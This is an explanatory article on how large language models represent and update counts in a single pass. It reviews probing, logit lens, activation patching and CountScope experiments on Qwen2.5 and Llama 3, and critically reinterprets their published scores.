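# How large language models represent and update counts internally

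## What counting in a single pass involves and how it is studied

In single-pass counting, a language model computes a count from the prompt and gives it in the first token of its reply, without first writing a numbered list or a running total. For example, given the text "apple, apple, apple, apple, apple" and asked how many items the list contains, the model answers "5". An ordinary computer program would keep a variable and add 1 to it for every apple, but nobody programmed such a variable into the language model. The model computes activations, which are long rows of numbers, for each piece of the text, and something in them must differ between a list of five apples and a list of six. Research on counting looks for that difference and examines how it changes along the list and how the model uses it to produce the answer.

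Researchers need to read and overwrite a model's internal values to study how it counts, so in practice they use models with openly published weights. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the causal evidence. It appeared in June 2026 in the proceedings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and covers both text-only models and models that take images.

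### How a transformer processes a list

The models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Models differ in how they split text, and they don't always split it where a reader would. For example, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, we assume that each apple and each comma is one token, so the list of five apples has nine tokens, five for the items and four for the separators.

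The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Hasani and colleagues use most, has 28 of them. Each layer computes something and adds it to the vector, so that the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This accumulating vector is the token's residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector h of token t after layer l is

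h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of its MLP block.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from the current token's vector, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of every token it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that token gets. The weights add up to 1, so the head returns a weighted average of the values. This makes counting awkward, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over five identical vectors returns the same result as it would for two. The count therefore has to be represented in some other way.

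An MLP block processes one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. It could turn a "2" already in the vector into a "3", but it cannot access the vectors of the other apples. After the last layer, the output head converts the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The answer "5" comes from the vector of the prompt's last token.

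An attention head can read from the current token and earlier ones, but not from later ones. In a list of apples, the activations at the third apple are therefore the same whether the list stops there or continues to nine, so they can encode "three so far" but not the total. If the question comes after the list, the activations at the apples cannot depend on it, so any count they encode was computed without information from the question.

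Each layer updates all positions at the same time, so the model does not finish processing the first apple in the list before starting on the second. A head in layer l reads the vectors produced by layer l−1, as the update rule in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) shows, so it has no access to what layer l is computing for the neighbouring token.

A model could count a list of apples by passing a running count from each apple's position to the next. The second position would take the "1" from the first and turn it into "2", and the third would turn that "2" into "3". Each step takes at least one layer. If the "2" first exists after layer 6, the third position can use it in layer 7 at the earliest, and the fourth can use the resulting "3" in layer 8. Reaching the ninth apple therefore takes at least eight more layers than stopping at the first, and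 a long enough list would need more layers than a 28-layer model has. A transformer could instead gather the information it needs from all eight earlier apples at the ninth position within one layer, so a count of nine need not appear any later than a count of two. Much of the dispute about counting is over which of these methods real models use, or in what mixture.

The limit applies to a single pass. When a model writes out its steps, it adds each new token to the input and runs through all its layers again, so it can carry a total forward in the text.

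### Reading activations

The simplest way to test whether an activation contains a count is with a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many lists, records an activation vector h for each (for example, at the last item in layer 10), and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the true number of items. Some probes are classifiers with one output per number, but they work the same way. The researcher then tests the probe on lists not used for fitting. If it predicts their counts accurately, the activations at that layer contain the count in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

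Decoding a count from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that count. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe is separate from the model and the model may never use the information the probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and adds that activations have so many dimensions that a probe may well pick up a spurious correlation. In counting tasks, for example, the count can correlate with token position. In a list of one-token items separated by commas, the nth item is always token 2n−1 of the list, so a probe trained to predict the count can succeed by reading the token's position, even if the model doesn't count at all.

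The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output head, which normally runs only after the last layer, to the vector at an intermediate layer, and shows which word would rank first if processing stopped there. When it works, it gives a readable trace of how a prediction develops across layers. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked word.

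The lens is particularly weak in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that it fails to decode them properly, and that its top predictions there are mostly words outside the thousand most frequent. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that the lens is systematically biased, giving some words more probability than the model's final layer does. That paper proposes a corrected version, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer.

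Neither lens seems to work well on numbers. Hasani and colleagues found the logit lens too noisy to rely on for counting, and the tuned lens revealed no meaningful pattern. Both lenses estimate which token a vector is about to predict, and after the fifth apple the next token is likely to be a comma or the end of the line. The vector may hold a "5" for later use without favouring "5" as the next token, so both lenses could miss it. Because the lenses failed, Hasani and colleagues built CountScope, which moves an activation into a minimal counting prompt and records the number that the model then gives.

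### Changing activations

CountScope is a form of activation patching, which tests whether a count found in a model's activations affects its output. The basic experiment takes three runs, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) calls clean, corrupted and patched. For counting, the model might first process a list of five apples (the source), and the researcher saves its activations. In the second run, the model processes a list of three (the target) and answers "3". In the third, it processes the list of three again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the one at the last apple in some layer, with the corresponding activation from the list of five. If the answer changes to "5", that activation carried enough of the difference between the lists to change the answer.

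This is interchange patching. There are two cruder forms, which need no second prompt:

- Zero patching sets the chosen activations to zero and checks whether the answer breaks.
- Mean patching replaces them with their average over a dataset, which removes what is specific to this list and keeps what all the lists share.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer interchange to zeroing in most situations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An activation of zero has no special meaning in a transformer, and zeroing removes everything the activation encodes, including that the word is a fruit, that it is in a list, that the text is English, and possibly a count. A wrong answer afterwards shows only that something in the activation was needed. Interchange between a list of five and a list of three changes little except the number, so an effect is far more likely to be about the number.

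Zeroing also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda's results suggest how much such choices can matter, though they tested random noise rather than zeros. They repeated an experiment on where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, once by adding noise to the key words and once by swapping in similar words. Peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words, and the sharp peak in the middle layers that had made the experiment well known was not salient with swapped words.

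Patching can also miss components that contribute to an answer, so a patch with no effect is only weak evidence that a component is unused. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Restoring one activation has no effect if the answer depends on two together, and corrupting one has no effect if another can replace it. Transformers do contain such backups, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which they made up for roughly 0.7 of the effect of a disabled component.

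A successful patch at layer 15 carries over everything that layers 1 to 14 computed for that token, so it shows that the count was present by layer 15, but not that layer 15 produced it.

For lists, it matters a great deal whether patching is online or offline. In online patching, the researcher replaces a value during the run, and all later computation uses the replacement. If the researcher overwrites the second apple's vector at layer 5, the computations for the third, fourth and fifth apples use the altered vector from layer 6 on, which may change their own counts. In offline patching, the model first processes the whole list undisturbed, and the researcher then replaces some of the stored values. The values already computed for the other apples stay the same, and only the step that reads the answer uses the altered ones. Offline patching is therefore better for finding where the answer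 is read from, and online patching for finding how one item affects the next. Patching an early apple might have no effect offline but a large effect online, and the two results would not contradict each other.

These experiments are based on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a chosen component. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied it to questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" They found that attention carried the operands to the last token and that MLP blocks in the middle-to-late layers produced the result.

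### The counting task of Hasani and colleagues

Hasani and colleagues use very plain text prompts, each with a list of one to nine items drawn from nine fruits (apple, orange, peach, fig, mango, pear, coconut, cherry, plum). Monotypic lists repeat one fruit, while polytypic lists mix several, with each appearing once or some appearing more than once. The question, placed before the list (question-first) or after it (question-last), is how many items there are in total or how many there are of one kind. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers check them on a Llama 3 model of similar size.

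Before looking inside, one wants to know whether the models can do the task. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and list | Question-last, one kind | Question-last, all items | Question-first, one kind | Question-first, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, monotypic | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5, polytypic with repeats | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5, polytypic without repeats | 57.7 | 100 | 89.1 | 100 |
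| Llama 3, monotypic | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3, polytypic with repeats | 94.4 | 6.2 | 89.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3, polytypic without repeats | 100 | 99.2 | 78.4 | 100 |

On monotypic lists, both models answer correctly more than 90% of the time, wherever the question is placed. But the samples look small, because every monotypic percentage in the paper is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that each is based on 36 lists. If so, Qwen2.5 got 33 right and Llama 3 got 34, a difference of one list.

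Models do worse on polytypic lists. Llama 3 almost never gives the total when fruits recur, scoring about as badly as a model that counted the kinds of fruit instead of the fruits. Qwen2.5 has trouble even with what should be the easiest case, where every fruit appears once. The number of apples is then 1, but the model still gets it wrong more than 40% of the time when the question comes last. Monotypic lists are therefore the safest for causal experiments, since the model mostly succeeds on them and there is a working process to study. In these lists, however, the count, the token's position and the number of commas all rise together, so the experiments have to separate them by intervention.

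### The Causal Influence score

To summarise a patching experiment in one number, Hasani and colleagues define the Causal Influence (CI) score. The hypothesis under test predicts a new answer after the patch. The old answer is the one that belongs to the target list. With "before" for the ordinary run on the target list and "after" for the patched run,

CI = ½ × [ (P_after(new) − P_before(new)) + (P_before(old) − P_after(old)) ]

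where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first bracket is the gain of the new answer, the second the loss of the old one. The score is 1 if the patch moves the model from complete confidence in the old answer to complete confidence in the new one, and 0 if nothing happens. It adapts a measure from Stolfo and colleagues, who used relative changes in probability where CI uses plain differences.

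In one case, Hasani and colleagues copied two items, with the comma between them, from one list into another in Qwen2.5 and predicted the total the model would then report. The probability of the predicted total rose from about 0 to 0.82, and that of the old answer fell from about 1 to 0. The average of the two changes is ½ × (0.82 + 1) = 0.91, which strongly supports their hypothesis.

The score can be positive even when the prediction fails. When Hasani and colleagues copied only one item, the probability of the predicted total stayed at 0.00 while that of the old answer fell to 0.54, which gives a CI of ½ × (0 + 0.46) = 0.23. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem in measures built on a difference, since a patch that merely damages the model lowers the old answer's probability and looks like partial success. Damage alone can raise CI to 0.5, so a score below that is weak evidence for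 the hypothesis without checking the two probabilities separately.

CI can also be too low. With three copied items, the predicted total reached a probability of 1.00, the highest possible value, but CI was only 0.72. The old answer kept an average probability of 0.28. Two different answers cannot have probabilities that add up to 1.28, so the predicted total must have been the same number as the old answer in some of the list pairs. Those pairs contribute exactly zero to CI however well the hypothesis does.

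Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding the same amount to a word's raw score in the output head can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Like Zhang and Nanda, they recommend measuring the difference between raw scores instead. A gap between a CI of 0.6 and one of 0.8 may therefore correspond to a rather small difference inside the model.

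## Where in the prompt the count is stored

Hasani and colleagues first divided the prompt into two parts, the list and the question, to test which one the answer depends on. In these tests they put the question last, so the model computed any number stored in the list before it read the question.

### Removing and swapping the list

The first test applied offline zero patching to every list token in Qwen2.5-7B. This lowered the probability of the right number by 0.65 on average, while zeroing the question instead lowered it by only 0.03.

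These averages hide a lot. Hasani and colleagues break the drops down by the number of items in the list:

| Items in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the list is zeroed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Drop when the question is zeroed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

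Zeroing the list changes almost nothing when it has only one or two items, and leaving out the one-item lists would raise the average drop to 0.73. The question has the same wording for every list, so the model can't get the count from the question alone. Either the model guesses well, or the count is also stored somewhere outside the list.

When the list is erased, the model could plausibly be guessing a small number, but the guess would have to vary with the length of the gap. A fixed guess of "1" would be wrong for two apples, and the probability of "2" hardly fell either. The guess could vary because zeroed tokens still take up positions in the prompt.

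Alternatively, the model may have already copied the small counts to the question tokens while processing the prompt normally. Offline patching would leave those copies intact. The counts 1 and 2 would then exist in two places, and zeroing either place alone would do no harm, which matches the table. Zeroing both at once would test this. The experiment therefore locates the count in the list only for lists of three or more items.

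The second test swapped activations between two prompts with lists of different lengths. Swapping the activations from the lists gave a CI of 0.61 and moved the model's answers to the imported list's count, while swapping those from the questions gave a CI of 0.02.

Unlike zeroing, the swap shows that the list tokens carry a particular number. A CI of 0.61 is not far above the 0.5 that damage alone can produce, but it does imply some transfer. The new answer's gain and the old answer's loss must add up to 1.22, and the loss cannot exceed 1, so the new answer gained at least 0.22 on average.

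Swapping the question tokens, which come after the list, had an effect of only 0.02. The model therefore seems to take the count directly from the list, rather than having the question tokens gather it for the prompt's last token. However, the 0.02 is an average over all counts, so it could hide an exception at 1 and 2.

### The last item

Hasani and colleagues then zeroed the activations of single items. Zeroing the last item had the largest effect, lowering the probability of the right number by 0.95 on average. This fits better with a total that is already there when the list ends, since only the last apple's activations can reflect the whole list. If the model instead added up one contribution from each apple when answering, removing any apple should have about the same effect.

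Oddly, zeroing only the last item does more harm than zeroing the whole list. Part of the explanation must be which lists went into the average. In a one-item list, the last item is the whole list, and zeroing the whole list did no harm. An average of 0.95 with a reported spread of 0.04 is therefore very unlikely to include such lists.

For longer lists, a running count stored at every item would explain the difference. Erasing only the fifth apple leaves a "4" stored at the fourth, so the model can give "4" a high probability and "5" almost none. If all five are erased, no competing number remains, and the model may still give "5" a fair share of the probability. This is a conjecture, because the published figures show how far the probability of the right number fell but not which number replaced it.

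In a follow-up study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the same concentration at the end of each part of a longer list. They divided lists into parts with vertical bars and had the model write down the count of each part before the total. When they zeroed the last item in a part of four, along with the comma before it (", apple"), the model became much less likely to write "4" for that part.

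### How CountScope reads a number

Zeroing shows that the model needs a token but not what the token's activations contain. For that, Hasani and colleagues built CountScope, which works as follows:

1. The model processes a source list, and the researchers save the activations at one token, for example the fifth apple.
2. They write a minimal target prompt, with a placeholder item and a question about how many of that item there are.
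3. While the model processes the target prompt, they overwrite the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
4. They record the probability that the model gives to each number as its answer.

The target prompt contains one placeholder, so the correct answer is 1. If the model answers "5", that number must have come from the transplanted activations.

CountScope is based on Patchscopes, a framework that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024. Patchscopes moves an activation from its original prompt into a target prompt, written so that the model will put the activation's content into words. CountScope adapts this method to numbers, mainly by changing the target prompt.

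The logit lens and the tuned lens probably failed because the next word in the middle of a list is usually a comma. CountScope avoids this problem by putting a question after the activation, so the next word should be a number.

A CountScope reading is also better evidence than a linear probe's that the language model uses the count, because CountScope relies on the model's own way of answering counting questions. But this makes the reading harder to interpret. An activation that meant "fifth in the sequence" might also lead the model to answer "5" when asked how many items there are, so the decoded number alone doesn't show whether the activation held a position or a count.

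### What each item carries

Hasani and colleagues applied CountScope to each item in turn, this time with the question before the list. The decoded count rises with each item, most clearly in monotypic lists, where the first apple decodes as 1, the second as 2, and so on into the larger counts.

In polytypic lists, where every fruit appears once, the readings follow the position slightly less closely. Hasani and colleagues attribute this to the variety of items. They also found that decoding from mixed lists is less confident when the question comes last. This matters when combining the experiments, because the zeroing and swapping tests put the question last, while the item-by-item readings put it first. A model may well store the count more clearly when the question comes before the list.

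Lists of fruit are artificial, so Hasani and colleagues also tried what they call free-form text. One template begins "Short report: Keyword: [WORD]. Repeat: [WORD]. Confirm: [WORD]." and continues in the same way, with an object's name in each gap. The number matching the word's place in the series got an average probability of 0.81, and the other numbers got 0.02. The heatmap, which covers five positions, shows 0.97 to 1.00 for the right number, so the average presumably includes other cases.

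The result shows that a running count can form without commas and without adjacent items. It is weaker evidence about ordinary prose, because the template is a labelled list in which every item follows a colon and precedes a full stop. Ordinary prose about apples would mention them at irregular intervals, in sentences of different lengths, and sometimes as "they".

In models that take images, part of the count also appears in the background around the objects, much as part of it appears in the tokens between the items in text.

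### What the commas carry

Using CountScope, Hasani and colleagues got clearer readings of the count from the commas between the fruits than from the fruits themselves, especially in polytypic lists and at higher numbers, such as 8, in monotypic ones.

The count decoded from a comma is also one ahead, except at the first comma, which decodes as 1. Each later comma decodes as the number of the item after it, so the third decodes as 4. A comma after the third apple means that a fourth is coming, and training to predict the next token may lead the model to represent the next item's number early. So in a list of three or more items, the last comma already decodes as the correct total.

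In a follow-up study of lists divided by bars, Hasani and colleagues could reliably decode each part's count from its last comma. Decoding from the last item was equally reliable in the first part but less reliable in later parts, where some of the information moved to the bar.

The total seems to be stored in at least two places, the last item and the comma before it. The drop of 0.95 from zeroing the last item is therefore harder to explain, because the comma should have served as a backup. Perhaps the model doesn't use the count at the comma when the question comes last, or zeroing the last item disrupts how the model reads the tokens around it. The follow-up study zeroed both together, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

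Hasani and colleagues tested whether the model uses the counts stored at the commas by copying the first comma's activations onto every other comma in the list, leaving the items unchanged. The probability of the right number fell by 0.75 in monotypic lists and 0.97 in polytypic ones. The supplement reports the drops by list length, which rise from 0.26 with three items to 0.83 with five and about 1 from six onward in monotypic lists, and from 0.52 to 1 in polytypic lists. These drops average 0.80 and 0.85, which doesn't match the main text, but both sets of figures suggest that the model uses the counts at the commas.

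Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model's output follows the altered commas rather than the items, but the drops don't quite establish that. A model that followed the commas should give a particular wrong answer, presumably a very low number, and the published figures measure only the loss of the right answer. Copying one activation over as many as seven others could also cause the drops simply by disrupting the counting process.

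Hasani and colleagues' other patching experiments are more informative here because each should produce a specific new answer. In one, they copied the last two items of one list over the first two of another, which should make the model continue counting from the first list's total. In the other, they swapped the last two items of two lists, which should leave the model with the highest count still present. They ran each experiment with the items and the comma between them, the items alone, and the comma alone. The table gives the average probability they report for the predicted answer when the question comes first.

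| Experiment and model | Items and comma | Items only | Comma only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to the start, Qwen2.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Copy to the start, Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Swap the ends, Qwen2.5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Swap the ends, Llama 3 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.49 |

In Qwen2.5, the two fruits transfer more of the count than the comma does, while in Llama 3 a single comma transfers more than two fruits. Neither kind of token transfers the full count on its own in either model. The claim that models count by their separators is therefore too simple, and it is probably wrong for Qwen2.5.

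### Lists with missing or irregular separators

If the commas did all the work, removing them should ruin the answer. Hasani and colleagues tested this without any patching, by changing the separators in the prompt. These are the percentages of right answers on monotypic lists:

| Separators | Qwen2.5, question-last | Qwen2.5, question-first | Llama 3, question-last | Llama 3, question-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
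| Commas throughout | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Some replaced with other separators | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Some deleted | 55.6 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| Some repeated | 8.3 | 16.7 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| None | 97.2 | 100 | 19.4 | 25.0 |

Qwen2.5 does at least as well with no separators as with commas. Assuming again that each cell stands for 36 lists, it got 35 or 36 right without separators and 33 with commas. But it got only 3 right when other separators replaced some of the commas, even though the number of apples and the number of separators stayed the same. It would score about the same by always giving one number.

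Qwen2.5 seems to need a regular pattern, and "apple apple apple" is as regular as "apple, apple, apple". In the comma-copying experiment, copying the first comma's activations onto the others leaves the commas and the apples with conflicting numbers. A model can fail because of this conflict even if it doesn't depend on commas in general.

Llama 3 fails with irregular separators and also with none. It might be counting the stretches of text between commas. Deleting a comma merges two stretches, which would make the count too low, while doubling one leaves the stretches mostly as they were. Llama 3 does in fact cope much better with repeated commas than with deleted ones. A plain tally of commas would predict trouble in both cases. (This reading goes beyond what Hasani and colleagues claim. They conclude only that Llama 3 relies more heavily on separators.)

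Qwen2.5 also depends more on commas in mixed lists. Without separators, its accuracy is about 75% when every fruit appears once and around 30% when fruits recur. This agrees with the CountScope readings, where commas had the largest advantage over items in polytypic lists.

### Count or position

The fifth apple in a comma-separated list is the ninth token, the fifth item and the apple that brings the count to five. CountScope decodes a "5" there, which could reflect any of these facts. Token position is the least interesting of them, since a model that only tracked position would not be counting.

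Several results are evidence that the decoded number doesn't simply reflect token position. In the lists with vertical bars, Hasani and colleagues found that the number starts again after each bar, so an apple far into the prompt can decode as 3, which absolute token position cannot explain. But they told the model in advance that bars separated the groups, and distance from the last bar would explain the readings just as well. In polytypic lists grouped by fruit, the number starts again at each new type of fruit, even without a bar.

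The separator tests give some evidence that Qwen2.5 does not work out the count from token distance. The fifth apple is the fifth token in a list without commas and the ninth in a list with them, so a model that used distance would need a different conversion for each format. Qwen2.5 gets both kinds of list right. Replacing some of the commas with other separators hardly changes the distances, at least if each replacement is a single token, so a readout based on distance should still work, but Qwen2.5's accuracy collapsed.

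A more direct control is to change a token's apparent position while leaving its content alone. This is possible because current models represent position by rotating the queries and keys inside the attention heads. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) used this control on a different task, with prompts that pair entities with attributes. The experiment gradually moved two entities' positions past each other. The model's answers changed little, though they should have switched completely if it had relied on position to keep the pairs apart. For counting, one could shift the fifth apple to the ninth apple's usual position and check whether CountScope still gives 5.

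Even if token position is ruled out, the "5" might mean "fifth item" rather than "five apples so far". There is independent evidence that models track the order of items. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) studied prompts that say which object is in which box, and found a direction in the activations that mainly encodes the order in which the boxes and objects appear. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model name a different object for the same box. The task involved no counting, so language models may compute an order index routinely and use it to answer counting questions.

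In a monotypic list the distinction is mostly one of wording, because the index of the last item is the number of items. A model that gives this index as the total has counted correctly. One behavioural finding suggests that models cannot use the index for every purpose. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models report the length of a list with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion, yet models often fail to retrieve an item when given its position. If each item carried a clear number that the model could search for, finding the third item should be easy. But retrieval is harder than reporting length, especially when the position is counted from the end of the list, so this is fairly weak evidence about what is stored at each item.

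Mixed sequences separate the count of target items from the sequence length, because the eighth item can be the third apple. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) varied the two independently and fitted a separate linear readout for each in six models. The readouts for the count explained between 70% and 99% of its variation, and those for length between 37% and 100%. The cosine between the two readout directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.42 across the models, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. These models therefore represent the count of target items at least partly separately from sequence length.

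That count is approximate. The readout gave the exact number in only 19% to 29% of trials and came within one of it in 43% to 86%. A readout fitted on sequences of a single repeated item did not work on mixed sequences. The very clean numbers that researchers find in single-item sequences may therefore be a different quantity from the one a model uses to count apples among other fruit.

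## How the count changes from one item to the next

CountScope decodes a 4 at the fourth apple in a list and a 5 at the fifth, but that doesn't show that the model gets the 5 from the 4. The model may keep a running count, computing each apple's number from the previous one. Or it may add up the apples at the end, when it has to answer, and hardly use the earlier numbers. It could also compute the 5 at the fifth apple using information from all four earlier apples at once, without using the 4.

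Models could plausibly compute a count by adding up at the end, because they do something similar on a related task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that described the contents of seven boxes, gave instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then asked what one box contained. They trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token of the prompt. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about scored close to 0.9 (chance is 0.5). The researchers also couldn't decode a box's new contents at the instruction that changed them. They conclude that the model collects the relevant objects once it reaches the question, rather than updating the boxes' contents as it reads.

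This task differs from counting because the word "watch" is in the prompt, so the model can retrieve it at the end. A list of five apples doesn't contain "5". Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects explicitly leaves a model with less need to track changes step by step.

### The continued-counting experiment

To find out whether the count really continues from item to item, Hasani and colleagues copied the activations of the last k items of a source list over the first k items of a target list. They patched online, so the copied activations could affect the later items. With a running count, the model should carry on from the end of the source list and answer

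N_source + N_target − k

Suppose the source has six apples, the target has five, and k is 2. The first two apple positions in the target then hold the activations of the source's fifth and sixth apples. The count should be 7 instead of 3 at the third apple, 8 at the fourth and 9 at the fifth, so the model should answer 6 + 5 − 2 = 9.

The other accounts predict different answers. The text still contains five apples, so a model that added them up at the end would answer 5. A model that derived each apple's number from its position in the prompt would also answer 5, since the patch doesn't move the last three apples. A model that reported the largest number stored in the list, without continuing from it, would answer 6.

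Hasani and colleagues report that CountScope does decode N_source + 1 at the first item after the copied ones. For the final answer, they give these average CI scores for Qwen2.5:

| Prompt order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-first | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Question-last | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The prediction scores very well when the question comes first and two items are copied. The score for three items is too low because the average includes pairs whose predicted total equals the old answer. This happens when the source has exactly k items, since the formula then gives N_target. For example, copying all three apples of one list over the first three of another should not change the answer, so such a pair can't be used to test the hypothesis.

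The old answer kept a probability of 0.28 at k = 3, so nothing changed in probably about 28% of the pairs. The other 72% produced the whole CI of about 0.72, so their average was close to 1. The same correction would raise Llama 3's score at k = 3 from 0.67 to about 0.93, assuming that the same pairs went into its average. The scores at k = 2 don't seem to need correcting, because the old answer's probability was 0.00 in Qwen2.5 and 0.01 in Llama 3, and including pairs in which nothing changed would have made it higher. So in both models, the effect seems to grow with each item copied.

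### Why one item is not enough

Copying a single item fails almost completely. The table gives the average probability of the predicted answer and of the old answer when the question comes first. The row for "nothing" comes from the comma-only condition at k = 1, which has no comma between items to copy, so it should show the models' normal behaviour.

| What is copied | Qwen2.5, predicted | Qwen2.5, old | Llama 3, predicted | Llama 3, old |
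|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| One item | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Two items, no comma | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The comma between two items | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Two items and their comma | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Three items, no commas | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| The two commas between three items | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Three items and their commas | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

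The missing comma could explain much of this in Llama 3, which relies more on commas, but it can't be the main reason in Qwen2.5. There, copying two apples instead of one raises the probability of the predicted answer from 0.00 to 0.58, even when no comma is copied.

Copying one apple changes the output, but not to the predicted total. In Llama 3, the predicted and old answers have a combined probability of 0.29, so most of the probability went to other numbers. Perhaps the copied apple keeps its large number but the later apples don't continue from it. A model that outputs the largest stored number would then switch to the source's count when the source list is longer, and keep the old answer otherwise. That would leave the old answer with very roughly half of its probability, which fits the 0.54 in Qwen2.5 better than the 0.26 in Llama 3. The published tables don't list the other numbers,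 so this is a guess.

### Whether the update uses only the latest count

Hasani and colleagues conclude that the counter is "memoryless", meaning that each update depends on the most recent count and not on the items before it. The experiment supports only part of this. The answer of 9 in the example is hard to explain unless the count at the later apples continues from a number stored in the copied ones. This is good evidence against the idea that the model tallies the apples at the end without using the stored numbers, at least when the question comes first.

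But if only the latest count mattered, one item should be enough, because an apple that encodes a count of 6 should lead the next apple to encode 7, whatever came earlier. The score at k = 1 is therefore evidence against the strict version of the claim.

The successful cases can't establish it either, because the copied items are always at the start of the list. In the example, the only apples before the third are the two copied ones. A model that used just the latest number would continue with a 7, and so would one that combined the numbers from every earlier apple, since all of those numbers come from the source. To tell these two models apart, the experimenter has to leave some of the earlier items untouched.

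*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* did this with longer sequences in three newer open models. It copied the last items of a donor sequence over those of a recipient sequence, left the earlier items unchanged, and then added items that neither run had processed. If the donor had 30 items, the recipient had 40, and three more followed, continuing the donor's count would give 33, while counting the text afresh would give 43.

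Copying the activations for one, two or four items from a donor sequence into a recipient sequence had no effect in gpt-oss-20b. When eight items were copied, the model continued correctly from the donor's count on every pair used to choose the procedure. On 13 new pairs, its answer was exact on 10 and within one on 12. Gemma-4-26b needed twelve items and was exact on 9 of 20 new pairs, and gpt-oss-120b was exact on 7 of 18. In two controls, writing the recipient's own activations back and copying from a donor with the same count changed nothing. When the copied items came from the middle of the donor sequence, the answers mostly continued from the count at that point, not from the donor's total.

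So these models do carry a count forward, but they do it through a stretch of eight to twelve items. The same mechanism could explain why two items were enough in Qwen2.5. If each new item combines the numbers from many recent items, two apples copied into the start of a list would set the count because no earlier items carry a different one. Two items copied into the middle of a long sequence would be outnumbered by items that still carry the old count. The experiments also differ in models, list lengths and the layers patched, so the comparison is loose. Copying two apples into the middle of a short list in Qwen2.5 would test this explanation directly.

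All nine of Gemma's exact answers came from pairs where the copied count was no higher than the recipient's own, but a purely memoryless counter would continue as easily from a higher number as from a lower one. This suggests that something besides the copied count also influenced the answers, perhaps the untouched items or the token positions. There is some evidence for position, since padding that brought the recipient's positions closer to the donor's made the answers more accurate.

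In all three models, the copied activations had an effect only when inserted by layer 8 or 9. The necessary information from earlier items has apparently reached the later ones by then, though this doesn't show whether the update needs more layers for larger counts.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* also edited the stored counts in six models. It moved the count-related part of the activations forward or backward by a chosen number, at every item from some point in the sequence onward. A model that relied entirely on the stored counts should change its answer by the same number. In three of the models, the stored counts partly influenced the answer, which moved by 0.20 to 0.52 for each unit of the edit at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. In the other three, the answer hardly moved. Edits at the earliest layer tested had no effect in any model, perhaps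 because later layers recomputed the count from the tokens.

### When the question comes last

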